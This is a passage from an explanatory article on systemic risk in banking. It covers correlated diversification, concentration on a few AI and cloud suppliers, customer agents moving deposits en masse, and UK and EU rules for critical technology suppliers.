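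In the last row of the table, the banks diversify differently from one another, a solution that Beale and colleagues favour. The bank with 70% in A survives an 80% fall in B, and the other bank survives an 80% fall in A. Both banks are safer in this example than with equal halves, though with other numbers each might be less safe individually. If both banks instead chose 70% A, each would still have a 1.2% chance of failing, but they would always fail together. A supervisor who examined either bank alone could not tell whether the two had diversified differently or identically.

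### Banks that share a model supplier

The same tension arises when banks choose AI suppliers. Requiring each bank to use a thoroughly tested model is sensible for that bank, but may lead most banks to the same few models. Jón Daníelsson of the London School of Economics warns in Moneycab's *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken* that institutions using similar models and reacting at machine speed could turn a manageable shock into a systemic one. This is an expert's opinion, but something similar happened on a smaller scale in the flash crash of May 2010.

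The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms about AI in 2024. Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all mentions of model suppliers, and the top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of mentions in their category. Because these shares count mentions, they don't show how much of a bank's business would stop if a supplier failed. A supplier of a tool for summarising meetings counts as much as one whose model approves loans.

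Eastern Eye reports that the credit rating agency Moody's also warns of dependence on too few suppliers, and notes that banks could use several providers or run open models themselves. A second provider helps only if the bank can switch to it in practice, and it adds another point of failure if the bank needs both.

Moody's adds that AI could make it easy for customers to move deposits to whichever bank pays the most interest, a risk that would arise even if every bank's own systems worked perfectly. Suppose a million customers of one bank each have an agent that may move up to £5,000 without asking. If a tenth of the agents move the full amount on the same day in response to the same rate change, £500 million leaves the bank without any agent exceeding its limit.

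Supervisors have begun to regulate the suppliers as well as the banks. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Under rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must map what its services depend on, test whether those services would survive severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and its customers. The regulators can demand information, order the supplier to act and, as a last resort, restrict it from serving financial firms. These powers apply only after designation, and in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the government for not having designated any suppliers.

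The European Union has a similar law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, under which its supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. The supervisors can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes but cannot compel them to comply. National authorities can, however, order banks to stop using a supplier.

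Both regimes mainly aim to keep services running, so they suit an outage better than a model that stays online but misjudges credit. Neither limits how many banks may rely on one supplier, whereas the 2003 proposal on Windows would have set such a limit for operating systems. An order to stop using a supplier would halt all copies of its model at once, and if banks had nothing to switch to, it would cause the simultaneous outage that supervisors want to prevent. Supervisors could make such an order workable by requiring each bank to show in advance, with a live test, that it can approve loans and payments for several days without its main model.
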